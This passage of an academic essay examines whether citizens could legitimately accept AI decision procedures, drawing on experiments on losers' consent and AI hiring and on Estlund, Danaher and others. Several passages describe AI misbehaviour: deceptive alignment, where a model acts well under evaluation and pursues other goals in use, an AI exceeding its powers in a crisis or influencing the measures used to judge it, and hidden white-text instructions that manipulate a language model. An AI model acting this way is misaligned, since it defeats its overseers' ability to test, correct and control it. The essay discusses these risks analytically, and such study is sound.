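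Winning seems to matter less when the decision is real. When students only imagined deciding between charity and a celebration, winning raised acceptance by about 0.5. In the classrooms with real money, it raised acceptance by 0.11 to 0.36. The two imaginary versions had only 57 and 65 participants, and the real classes had talked the question over first, so we can't be sure that the money made the difference. But the comparison suggests that people may accept losing more readily in practice than they expect to. The procedure had little effect in most of the classrooms.

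Most of these experiments compared one respectable procedure with another. One of the larger procedural effects, 0.14, came from classes where the experimenters either respected the first vote or favoured the losing side by making everyone vote again. The findings therefore suggest that a decent government can do little to win over its opponents by changing how it decides. They don't show that people would accept a dictator's decision as readily as a parliament's.

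Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that we should compare participatory procedures with decisions by representatives, not with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. In twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants consistently thought the participatory process was fairer, even when they disliked the outcome. The comparison is sensible, but the result doesn't contradict Esaiasson and colleagues, who also usually found that people thought referendums were fairer. The two teams disagree mainly about how much perceived fairness matters if losers are hardly more willing to accept the decision.

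### What losers mean by "accept"

A low score for willingness "to accept and comply" is hard to interpret. Dana would pay the tax, but she might give a low answer because she doesn't accept that the tax is just. In the begging experiment, the researchers also asked people whether they would follow or oppose the decision. Dana would do both, by paying the tax and campaigning for its repeal.

Part of the effect of winning may therefore be harmless. People are likely to be more enthusiastic about decisions they agree with, even if they all think the government may enforce the ones they oppose. To find out whether losers reject a verdict's legitimacy or only its content, researchers would have to ask participants separately whether the decision was right, whether the government may enforce it, and whether they would obey it.

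The same ambiguity affects what these results imply for Estlund. They are a problem for anyone who hopes that a good procedure will make losers content, but Estlund's epistemic proceduralism requires only that losers have moral reasons to comply, which they could have even if they were still unhappy with the result.

### Losing more than once

Political scientists call the willingness of people on the losing side to recognise a result as legitimate *losers' consent*. Much of the research concerns elections, where losers consistently have a lower opinion of the political system than winners. People who have lost two elections in a row are also less satisfied with democracy than people who have lost only one of the two. These comparisons don't establish that losing is the cause, because supporters of losing parties may differ from other voters in many ways, and scandals or economic crises can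 occur between elections.

Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, avoided these problems by assigning losses at random. They asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three mock referendums on real proposals: making divorce quicker, lowering the voting age, and removing a reference to women's life in the home from the constitution. After each vote, the researchers told participants whether they had voted with the majority. The researchers had made up the majorities, and they explained this at the end.

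After the first vote, losers' willingness to accept and comply with the decision was 1.79 points lower than winners' on a seven-point scale. People who lost the third vote were less accepting of the result if they had also lost earlier votes. Each loss also reduced satisfaction with using referendums to make decisions. These effects accumulated at a steady rate.

People's opinion of the process fell much less than their acceptance of the decisions. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the process was fair averaged 5.82 among people who never lost and 5.09 among people who lost all three votes. Most of the fall in acceptance after a single loss therefore can't come from a belief that the vote was unfair. On average, people who lost all three votes still leaned clearly towards calling the process fair, which is some evidence that ordinary people can have Dana's combination of attitudes.

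Only people who lost every time showed a significant drop in support for the political system as a whole, and the drop was small. Compared with people who never lost, their satisfaction with democracy was 0.26 points lower on an eleven-point scale, and their political trust was 0.70 points lower on a scale from 0 to 40. Kern and colleagues suggest that a single win may have reassured the people who lost twice that they had a fair chance next time.

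That possibility matters for permanent minorities. Losing three mock votes in one sitting is mild compared with losing every decision about your children's schools for twenty years, and Kern and colleagues say they did not try to study systematic exclusion. The experiment at least gives no support to the idea that people get used to losing. It also suggests that whether someone accepts a verdict depends partly on earlier verdicts, which studies of a single decision can't detect.

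### Choosing an AI hiring system

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked people to choose between procedures instead of reacting to a verdict. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of AI hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. The researchers independently varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether it offered each of four safeguards.

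The table gives the effect of each feature on the probability that someone chose a system, averaged over all the other features.

| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 percentage points |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 points |
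| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 points |
| Applicants can appeal to a human after a rejection | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can opt out and ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 points |

The two forms of human involvement together had an effect of 27.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from the effect of wrongly rejecting 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants. The researchers varied the error rate separately, so they could see that participants preferred a human even when the stated error rate was the same. If participants took the stated rates at face value, accuracy wasn't the only thing they wanted from a procedure.

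Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why people value safeguards such as an appeal. They found that an appeal's value hardly changed with the error rate, and they could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. The value of the opt-out was equally stable, and that of the audit nearly so. If people valued an appeal only because it can correct mistakes, they would value it more when there were more mistakes to correct. At the lowest error rate in the study, 10 of every 100 qualified applicants are wrongly rejected, and at the highest, 30 are. If an appeal's value rose in proportion, it would be worth about 8 points at the lowest rate and 23 at the highest, given the observed average of 15.6.

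The result for human involvement was less clear. Human involvement had an effect of 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20 per cent, and 23.9 points at 30 per cent. The drop at 30 per cent is the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted a human mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, but it was not significant under a different statistical model.

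Wang and colleagues think these results are consistent with people valuing procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps because letting applicants appeal shows them respect. That would fit the earlier finding that people value a chance to speak even when it can't change the decision. But as Wang and colleagues note, participants may instead have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many mistakes, or assumed that a company offering appeals had a better system than its error rate suggested.

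Participants may also have treated the features as a checklist, giving each system credit for an appeal and for a low error rate without considering how the two would interact. The average payment and hourly rate imply that the whole survey took about five minutes. Earlier research suggests that people can handle this many choices without becoming careless, but a careful person might still not work out how many mistakes an appeal could reverse.

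On five-point scales, participants also rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that used it at 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. Someone who needs a job may submit to a procedure without accepting it, so an employer can't treat a large number of applications as approval of its software.

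### AI in public decisions

A job applicant can look for another employer, but a decision that binds everyone is harder to avoid. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people accept such decisions, although the AI didn't make them. They had 181 people in the United States vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Each person then learned that the majority had gone the other way on all three, a result the researchers had arranged in advance.

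Some participants first talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some saw a display that placed other interviewees along a line by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. They could click on these people to read about their experiences and hear recordings of them. The remaining participants had both the interview and the display, or neither.

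Among people who hadn't had the interview, the display increased trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how they were made by 0.77. It increased willingness to abide by them by only 0.34, and the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). The display had no clear effect on people's opinions of the proposals, so participants who saw it trusted the decisions more while still disagreeing with them.

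The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had little effect on most other measures. It also seems to have weakened the benefit of the display, which increased trust by only about 0.18 among people who had taken the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when it went against them. One participant said that if a proposal passed, "they must have listened", but didn't expect to feel heard if it failed. In research on how politicians respond to the public, Esaiasson and co-authors found that listening and explaining helped more than following majority opinion, but that people who disliked a decision found it hard to believe that politicians had listened.

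The display also illustrates MacCoun's warning. The researchers selected interviewees whose average predicted support matched the announced decision, so participants came to trust the decisions more after seeing evidence that the researchers had arranged. This was a reasonable way to run the experiment, but a government could use the same kind of display to make a rigged consultation look convincing.

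The result again seems to matter a lot when AI makes the decision itself. A team including the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer asked 929 people about AI systems that allocated resources in four imaginary situations. The researchers varied how transparent each system was and whether its decision favoured the participant. A favourable decision was the strongest predictor of whether people considered the system fair, trusted it and accepted it.

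Survey answers about giving AI political power vary widely with the question asked. In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2023) found that Germans were generally sceptical of using AI in politics and government. People more committed to liberal democracy were less willing to accept AI in high-level politics, but no less willing to accept it in routine administration. König expected people who favour rule by experts to be more willing to accept AI, but they weren't.

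By contrast, surveys by IE University, which König reviews, asked Europeans whether they wanted to reduce the number of members of parliament and give those seats to an AI. About half said yes. In 2021, support ranged from about 45 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 per cent in Spain. König points out that someone might have said yes simply to get rid of some politicians. König also cites a German study by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, who concluded that people may find AI unacceptable in European Union decision-making even if it produces better results. All these surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

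### Accepting a procedure before knowing its verdicts

Someone who approves of a referendum after winning it may only be pleased with the result. To find out whether people stand by a procedure when it goes against them, we need to know what they thought of it beforehand. The table compares the main experiments on this point.

| Experiment | What was at stake | Verdicts each person received | Did participants judge the procedure before learning the result? |
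|---|---|---|---|
| Esaiasson and colleagues, imaginary decisions | Nothing | One | No |
| Esaiasson and colleagues, school classes | The class's money | One | No |
| Kern and colleagues | Nothing, although the proposals were real | Three | No, but they rated democracy and political institutions |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | None | Yes, by choosing between systems |
| Fulay and colleagues | Nothing | Three, all unfavourable | No |

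Only Wang and colleagues asked people to evaluate procedures in advance, and they never gave anyone a verdict. Participants had to choose one system from each pair and could not reject both, so even someone who considered all AI hiring illegitimate would have added to the figures in favour of appeals and human involvement. The study therefore shows which systems people prefer, but not whether they would accept any of them.

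The other experiments have the opposite limitation. Kern and colleagues told participants the rules before they voted, but didn't ask whether they accepted those rules until all the results were in. Esaiasson and colleagues reminded people that a decision could be made in several ways, then assigned one of them without asking for agreement. None of these experiments had people first accept a procedure and then live with its verdict.

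Most of the experiments also studied losing, which isn't the same as being the victim of a mistake. A person can lose a referendum because she was wrong. Wang and colleagues used a clearer standard, an error rate based on qualified applicants whom the system rejected, but their participants only read about such errors.

A better test would recruit people for paid work and give half of them a chance to approve the screening system in advance, with its error rate stated and a real option to refuse. The other half would face the same system without being asked. Because people who approve may already be more trusting, the researchers would have to compare everyone offered the choice, including those who refused, with everyone who wasn't. Some qualified people would receive a rejection that an independent check had shown to be wrong. The researchers could ask them whether the rejection was right,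 whether the employer was entitled to act on it, and whether they would accept another decision from the same system. If the chance to approve made no difference to the second and third answers, it would be hard to argue that asking people in advance helps them accept a procedure's mistakes.

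## Whether citizens could accept an AI decision procedure once

A state that relied on AI to make binding decisions would have to justify them to everyone subject to them, because a taxpayer can't switch tax offices the way a job applicant who dislikes one company's screening software can try another company. The arguments about juries and majorities suggest that citizens could accept the AI as a procedure, perhaps in a single referendum, and then treat its mistakes as they treat a jury's. Estlund acknowledges the worry that wanting politics to find right answers will lead us to empower a wise elite, and an AI that judged better than any human would be an obvious candidate for that role.

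### Advising, deciding and making laws

How plausible this is depends on what the AI does. It could advise officials, for example by flagging suspicious tax returns for an inspector. It could decide individual cases under a law that citizens can repeal, for example by calculating each household's school-meals tax and sending the bills. Or it could make the laws, deciding whether to have a school-meals tax and who should pay it.

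In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) borrows a different classification from the debate about military drones. A system has a human *in the loop* if it acts only on a person's command, *on the loop* if it acts by itself but a person can override it, and *out of the loop* if nobody supervises it. This classification describes how closely people supervise each decision, not how much power the system has. Software that calculated everyone's tax without supervision would have less power than an AI whose bills parliament nearly always passed.

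When an AI only advises, the official remains responsible. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, if they were warned about its limitations. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) interprets the ruling as implicitly holding that the program could inform a sentence but not determine it. This distinction works only if judges are able to disagree with the program. If an official can't tell good advice from bad and always follows it, we should treat the AI as deciding, because its advice is in effect the verdict.

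An AI that decides cases under an ordinary law needs its own justification in addition to the law's, just as a tax office does. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes accuracy as necessary but insufficient, because public agencies also have to act within the law, give reasons, let people take part and submit to review.

### The argument for accepting an AI once

We can apply epistemic proceduralism to an AI as follows:

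1. A mistaken verdict can be legitimate if all qualified points of view can accept the procedure that produced it.
2. Public evidence could show that an AI has high epistemic value.
3. Putting an AI above everyone would not rank any citizen above another.
4. So all qualified points of view could accept the AI as a decision procedure.
5. So its mistaken verdicts could be legitimate, within limits, without citizens having to accept them one by one.

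The third premise is meant to distinguish an AI from an educated elite. Estlund's case against extra votes for the educated depends on invidious comparisons between citizens, and a rule that everyone must obey the AI involves no such comparisons. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues more generally that the most popular objections to epistocracy (rule by whoever is more likely to decide correctly) do not apply when the ruler is an AI.

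Accepting an AI decision procedure "once" can mean accepting the procedure instead of each verdict, or settling the matter for good with a single vote. The argument supports only the first. Estlund's acceptability is a condition that a justification has to keep meeting, not a one-time event like a referendum. If the AI became much less accurate ten years later, the justification would fail, however large the majority that had voted for the procedure.

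### Making laws and authorizing them

Estlund treats acceptability as necessary for legitimacy, so the first premise may be incomplete. Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that a society must also *authorize* its important decisions.

Slater starts from a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero to replace elected parliaments with legislatures chosen by lottery. Each legislature would have about 300 members and deal with one subject, such as farming or tax. Members would serve for three years, and a third would leave each year. Bribing them would be a poor investment, because each would have little influence and would soon be gone. Guerrero hopes the resulting laws would be better and closer to what people want.

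Slater argues that an AI might be better still if those two advantages were all that mattered. Slater imagines one called Landru, after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*. It tracks public opinion through surveys and social media, gives everyone's views equal weight and can change a policy as soon as opinion changes. Politicians get used to adopting its proposals. Eventually one politician goes against its advice, with bad results, and the angry public votes to defer to Landru automatically from then on.

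Slater infers that good, responsive laws can't be all that matters, though Guerrero never claimed they were. An assistant who orders new furniture without asking wrongs her employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. If the employer had authorized her to make such decisions, she would do no wrong, but Slater thinks the employer might still feel that something was missing. Similarly, a people governs itself only if its own choices make its laws what they are and it can take responsibility for them.

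Making a decision is therefore different from authorizing it. Irish voters authorized a change to the abortion law in a referendum after a citizens' assembly had considered the question. Similarly, an AI like Landru could draft every law in a country and still be an adviser, if the public or its elected representatives knew what they were approving.

The furniture example doesn't show that standing permission is defective, though. An employer who would rather not think about furniture seems to exercise her autonomy by leaving it to someone else. Slater also counts electing representatives as authorization, although voters know little about most of the laws their representatives will pass. By that standard, it is hard to rule out as authorization an election every five years in which citizens choose between an AI and a human government. Slater insists that authorization must be regular and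 informed, but doesn't say exactly how often a society would have to vote or on what. A single referendum on Landru would fail both conditions if voters had no idea what laws Landru would make.

*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* objects instead that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. If a country ends legal discrimination after decades of campaigning, its people have achieved something they would not have achieved had an AI abolished it on the first day. But the victims suffer discrimination throughout those decades, so the achievement seems a weak reason to prefer the slower method. The objection is weaker still against using AI in a tax office, because few people consider tax assessment a national moral achievement.

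Voting has another advantage over a system like Landru. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that under "one person, one vote" people can see that their votes count equally, but they can't check whether a language model has given equal weight to everything they wrote. They recommend using AI to help citizens understand what they and others want, and oppose making its summaries binding. Their objection applies to an AI that combines people's opinions. An AI that tried to work out what justice requires might not use those opinions at all, and its defenders would then have to rely entirely on the quality of its judgment.

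### What could show that an AI judges well

When an AI applies a law, we can often measure its accuracy. If the law exempts households with incomes under £20,000, auditors can pick 1,000 decisions at random, check the incomes by hand and publish the error rate. The auditors shouldn't work for the company that sells the system. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) stresses the importance of independent evaluation when companies report what their AI can do.

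No audit of this kind can establish whether the exemption is just, because the auditors would already have to know the right answer. If we scored the AI's answers against those of a panel of moral philosophers, people who disagree with the panel would have no reason to trust the score. Testing the AI on questions where almost everyone agrees, such as whether slavery is wrong, wouldn't help much either. A model can pick up those answers from its training text, and we need its judgment on the questions that divide us.

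We could instead test how well the AI predicts what people think. Revel and Pénigaud mention a study in which a language model, given an interview several hours long, simulated the interviewee's behaviour with 85 per cent accuracy. Such a test is useful if we want laws to follow public opinion, but it doesn't measure whether public opinion is right, so an AI could get a perfect score by predicting a majority's prejudices.

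Everyone could accept judging an AI government by whether it avoids Estlund's primary bads, such as famine and war, since nobody wants them. But these disasters are rare, so a generation without one would be only weak evidence that the government was safe. A government with a 2 per cent chance of causing one each year would cause one every fifty years on average, but it would still have about a 55 per cent chance of getting through its first thirty years without any (0.98 to the thirtieth power). That record also wouldn't show whether it taxed people justly.

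An AI's success at other tasks doesn't show that it would make good policy decisions. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but there is no comparable way to check a school-meals policy. An AI might be superhuman at mathematics yet no better than a parliament at weighing parents' freedom against children's welfare.

AI models also disagree about moral questions. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment that tested Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. But when saving five meant pushing someone off a bridge, or letting one hospital patient die who would otherwise live, Claude was very reluctant and the other three were not. If these questions have right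 answers, at least one of the models often gets them wrong, and we can't use an accuracy score to find out which. Agreement among the models wouldn't be strong evidence that they were right either, because different models tend to share errors.

Tests may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Rost mentions research on *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during evaluation but pursues different goals in use. Some models have said they suspected they were being tested, though this doesn't show that they behaved better because of it. But if a model can tell a test from real work, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real work. Jurors also know they are being watched, but this is true in every trial. For an AI that assesses taxes, the best remedy is to audit its real decisions. To audit an AI that makes laws,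 we would again need to know which laws were right.

If the AI were far more capable than any human institution, even its results might be hard to judge. Legislators can check a central bank's results against its inflation target. But Rost argues that a superintelligent authority would change the world so much that we couldn't easily tell what would have happened without it, and that it could influence the measures we used to judge it. We might also need its help to decide whether those measures were the right ones.

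A defender can reply that nobody has tested parliaments this way. Estlund's case for democracy rests on features of open debate, not on a record of right answers. We might make a similar case for a language model trained on more arguments than any person could read in a lifetime.

This reply makes it plausible that an AI would choose laws better than a lottery does, but it doesn't show that an AI would choose better than democratic debate does. Both might have modest epistemic value. If they do, the choice between them has to depend on other considerations, including who controls the AI and whether citizens can get rid of it.

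### Whether an AI's rule would leave citizens equal

The third premise is literally true, since neither Dana nor her neighbour ranks above the other if both must obey the AI. But an absolute monarch's subjects could be equal in the same way. Estlund objected to unequal voting because it formally and permanently places some people under others. A law-making AI would also formally, and perhaps permanently, place everyone under the AI.

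Obeying an AI can mean obeying the people who set its rules, just as obeying a traffic light means obeying the authority that decides where the lights go and how long they stay red. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) argues that if a system's rules coerce people, the people or organisation that set the rules are primarily doing the coercing, and the system is their instrument. This is an objection to the argument that obeying an AI is no more humiliating than obeying a traffic light because an AI is not a person.

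Their example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. This coerces nobody as long as the user can easily buy meat some other way. To remedy coercion by consumer products, it may be enough to offer a choice of products designed differently. A state can't offer this remedy, because Dana can't switch to a tax system with more libertarian programming the way she can switch shopping assistants.

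So if a few people set the aims of the state's AI, they rule everyone else. Danaher grants that a small group may control any algorithmic system, and says this would replace the threat of rule by algorithms with the threat of epistocracy, which is no improvement. The developers who control the AI might also be foreign. Engel notes that private companies build all the leading models and that nearly all the serious competitors are American or Chinese, the exception being the French company Mistral.

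Citizens could try to set the aims themselves. A parliament could pass a law stating what a just tax is, and engineers would carry it out as civil servants now do. This answers much of the objection, but Steingrüber and Baum identify two difficulties. People can reasonably disagree about the rules for choosing the aims, so we again need a procedure for settling disagreement about procedures. And if everybody has to accept the aims, they may be too vague to guide the system. "Treat people fairly" would leave the system to decide whether the school-meals tax is fair, and whoever filled in the details would have the real power.

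Experts might fill them in with a method for acting under moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one called *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, which the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. It weights each moral theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. Suppose the experts are 60 per cent sure of a theory on which the school-meals tax scores +10, and 40 per cent sure of a libertarian theory on which it scores −20. The total is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so they reject the tax. If they had set the libertarian score at −10, the total would have been +2 and they would have adopted it. Dana and her opponents could both accept the method and still disagree about these numbers, and whoever chose the numbers would be deciding what the law is.

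Even if the public agreed on precise aims, the AI might not follow them. In Engel's experiment, the researchers told each model to reason by strict moral duties, by the best overall consequences, or by a balance of the two. Gemini adapted well and Mistral somewhat, but Llama hardly changed its answers, and it was hard to get Claude to decide on consequences alone. Models may have become easier to steer since then, but a legislature would have to test this before claiming that the system's aims were the public's.

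### When a new model is a new procedure

Companies often replace and retrain their models. Engel's results suggest that we can't assume citizens who accepted an AI tax system in 2027 have also accepted the version running in 2032, because two models doing the same job may give opposite answers to a moral question.

Juries change too, with six new jurors for every trial in Prejuria, but nobody thinks that people must accept the jury system again each time. The case for juries depended on how they were chosen and how they heard the evidence, not on who the jurors were, and those rules stay the same. For the purposes of acceptance, a change therefore creates a new procedure if it removes the reason the old one was acceptable. The table applies this test to a tax AI that citizens accepted because audits showed it to be accurate.

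| What changes | Does the original reason still apply? |
|---|---|
| The same model runs on faster computers | Yes |
| The company retrains the model on new data | Not until new audits show that it is accurate |
| The ministry changes its instructions about which expenses count | No, because the system now applies a different rule |
| Another company's model takes over | Not until new audits show that it is accurate |
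| Nothing changes, but taxpayers learn to trick the system | No, because it is no longer accurate |

Keeping the software the same is therefore not enough. Engel describes how someone could hide an instruction in a document by writing it in white letters on a white background, so that a language model would read it but an official wouldn't notice it. This could make an AI unreliable without anyone altering it.

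A new model can also make fewer mistakes overall while getting wrong some cases that the old model got right. Suppose the old model is wrong about 500 of 10,000 households and the new one is wrong about 400. The new model might have corrected 400 of the old mistakes and made 300 new ones. If most of those 300 households belong to one linguistic minority, its members could reasonably deny that they had accepted the new model.

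To avoid a referendum on every update, citizens could accept a rule for choosing models instead of a particular model. For example, an independent office might test all candidates every year and adopt the one that makes the fewest mistakes, provided that it does no worse for any large group. The procedure citizens have accepted would then be the office together with its tests, so the office's judgment would have to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. That may be easy to achieve for tax assessments. But for an AI that makes laws, the office would have to decide which model understands justice best, so the people running it would have much of the power that the AI was supposed to keep out of human hands.

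Danaher describes how acceptance can lose its basis more gradually. People may begin deferring to a system for good reasons and continue after those reasons no longer hold. A system that is easy to understand at first may also become one that nobody can understand, without citizens ever reaching a point where they would naturally ask whether they still accept it.

### Opacity and legitimacy

Danaher's main argument is about this loss of understanding:

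1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits participation and comprehension.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so books may end up next to kitchen goods. The workers understand that this is meant to save space and time, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that something similar could happen to government. Companies keep their programs secret, machine-learning systems work out rules that their programmers can't always explain, and each program interacts with many others.

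He thinks citizens need to know more than roughly what a system does. If software picks out probable tax evaders, people must also be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail. Otherwise the state fails to respect them as moral equals.

Danaher models this argument on Estlund's but sets a stricter requirement. Estlund requires only that people be able to accept that a procedure tends to decide correctly, which they may be able to do without understanding how it reaches each decision. Juries deliberate in private and normally give no reasons, and as Engel says, human brains are at least as opaque as language models. But Engel adds that people have thousands of years' experience of dealing with other people. We know a good deal more about how jurors go wrong, for example through prejudice or boredom, than about how a new AI will.

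Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues against Danaher that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. For instance, an official who hides the reasons for a tax demand may be breaking a duty to explain it. But an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards apply to it with less force, and that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

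Volkov is probably right that opacity matters because of what people owe one another. But a government that uses an AI still owes its citizens explanations. The tax office owes Dana one even if its software doesn't, and buying software that nobody there understands doesn't remove that duty. Volkov's argument has more force if an AI has replaced the government altogether, since there might be no official left who owes her anything, but that would hardly make the arrangement more legitimate. Revel and Pénigaud argue that citizens need to deal with someone who can answer for a decision and whose conduct is reasonably predictable. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, but it isn't liable if the justification is false.

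Rost distinguishes two reasons why citizens might not understand an AI. *Opacity* means they can't access its reasoning, as with COMPAS, which its developer claimed was a trade secret. Disclosure or better research tools could solve that. *Incomprehensibility* means human minds couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Rost expects this from a superintelligent system, because forcing it to reason only in ways we can follow might remove the advantage that made us want it.

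Raz's account of authority could allow people to follow an adviser they can't understand if it had a good record. That works when we can check a system's results, but an AI that makes laws has no such record on contested questions of justice, so an explanation may be all we have to go on. Slater doesn't expect every citizen to understand the explanation, as long as some people do and can explain it to others. But Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that common ways of explaining algorithms make citizens newly dependent on others, including AI experts. If Dana had to take an expert's word that the AI was just, she would again face a claim to superior wisdom that she might reasonably doubt.

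This doesn't mean governments should avoid every system they can't fully explain. An opaque tool whose results anyone can check is much easier to accept than an opaque system that makes laws. Danaher thinks resisting algorithms altogether would be a mistake, because they can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss, and might be less biased than officials. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) also sees good reasons for governments to use them, despite the threat to legitimacy.

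### Acceptance that citizens cannot withdraw

An acceptance can count even if it is irrevocable, since a promise is binding because the person who made it can't simply take it back. But a promise binds only the person who makes it. If people vote from 18 until they die at about 80, roughly half the electorate is replaced in 31 years. So 31 years after a permanent handover to an AI, about half the adults living under it would have had no say in the handover, and eventually this would be true of everyone.

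Normative consent doesn't require actual consent, but it applies only if refusing would be wrong. A person might be wrong to refuse a reliable tax system that parliament could replace. It is much harder to see why she would be wrong to refuse one that nobody could ever replace, when a replaceable one would do the same work with less risk. A permanent transfer of law-making power also resembles Estlund's example of a law that takes away the vote. Even if such a law passed by a proper procedure, it would destroy that procedure, and so would be neither legitimate nor authoritative.

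Revel and Pénigaud think that the authorization of a superintelligent system would be unconditional in practice, whatever the law said, because nobody would feel qualified to overrule the system. This is a real danger, but not an inevitable one, because the right to remove someone doesn't depend on being wiser than they are. Voters regularly dismiss ministers who know more than they do, and patients can change doctors without knowing any medicine. To remove an AI, though, citizens would need a way to notice that things were going badly and something to put in its place.

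Rost therefore considers a legal right to switch the system off insufficient unless the people who hold it can use it with the abilities they have. For comparison, Roman dictators took full power in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after sixteen days. Rost points out that this worked because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. A much more capable AI might not face any such pressure.

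Limits on what the AI may decide could also weaken over time, and Rost describes three ways this might happen. A legislature pleased with the AI's work may give it more subjects to decide, the AI may exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards, and the boundaries between subjects may be unclear to begin with. Citizens could vote for every extension and still end up with an arrangement they would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once. Periodic reauthorization would help, particularly if the AI lost its powers automatically unless citizens renewed them, because its supporters would then have to make their case again without anyone having to campaign for its removal.

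Outsiders may be able to end the use of an AI decision procedure more easily than citizens can. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them for every customer within hours. A country that had used one of them to assess taxes would have lost its means of doing so without its citizens having a say. A state that wants its citizens' acceptance to matter would need either its own copy of the model or a substitute ready to use.

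It would also need officials who still knew how to do the work. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and can resist from within, and that algorithms remove this friction. If the AI has assessed every tax bill for twenty years, parliament may be free to repeal the law but have nobody left who can do the job. To prevent this, people could go on deciding a random 5 per cent of cases, which would also show how the AI's accuracy compares with theirs. If they got 10 per cent of cases wrong and the AI only 4 per cent, about 30 more households in every 10,000 would get a wrong bill in order to keep the AI replaceable.

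## Rejecting a particular AI result: appeal, explanation and withdrawal

Keeping human assessors in practice makes it possible to replace an AI, but most people who get a wrong bill just want someone to correct it. Take Dana's neighbour, who has no objection to the school-meals tax, and suppose an AI bills him for £600 by counting income he never received. There are four things he might do:

- **Comply while disagreeing.** He pays and goes on saying that the bill is wrong.
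- **Appeal.** He asks the tax office's reviewer to cancel the bill, and accepts that the reviewer will decide.
- **Override.** He puts his own judgment in place of the AI's, by paying only what he thinks he owes.
- **Withdraw acceptance.** He argues that the state should stop using the AI, even for bills that happen to be right.

He can combine some of these, for example by paying now and appealing later. Withdrawing his acceptance doesn't cancel his bill, because he may owe the tax no matter who calculates it.

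Officials can also override results. If the law lets an inspector replace the AI's figure with her own, her override is part of the procedure. An override by someone the procedure doesn't authorize to make one, such as a clerk who deletes the bill out of sympathy, is a *private veto*.

### Why an appeal is part of what people accepted

An appeal and a private veto both start with someone who thinks a result is wrong. With a veto, that person decides what happens next, whereas rules made in advance determine who hears an appeal, what evidence counts and how long people have to bring one. The neighbour accepted a procedure in which the AI sends a bill and a reviewer may correct it, so a cancelled bill is as much a verdict of that procedure as the original was. By appealing, he also risks losing and still having to pay.

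Someone with a private veto risks nothing, because they follow the procedure only when they agree with it. Suppose the AI sends 10,000 bills, of which 500 are too high, and everyone it overcharges notices. If one in ten of the other 9,500 households wrongly believes it was overcharged, private vetoes will cancel 950 correct bills along with the 500 wrong ones. That would produce more wrong results than before, and the cost would fall on the households that paid.

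This argument assumes that the appeal is genuine. If reviewers confirm every bill without reading the file, or take four years to answer, the neighbour isn't getting the procedure he accepted. That is a reason to withdraw his acceptance, and perhaps to protest, but it doesn't entitle him to decide his own tax bill. Even a genuine appeal has to end, and the last reviewer may be wrong. If so, the neighbour should usually pay while disagreeing, unless the result is too unjust to bind anyone.

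### What European law provides

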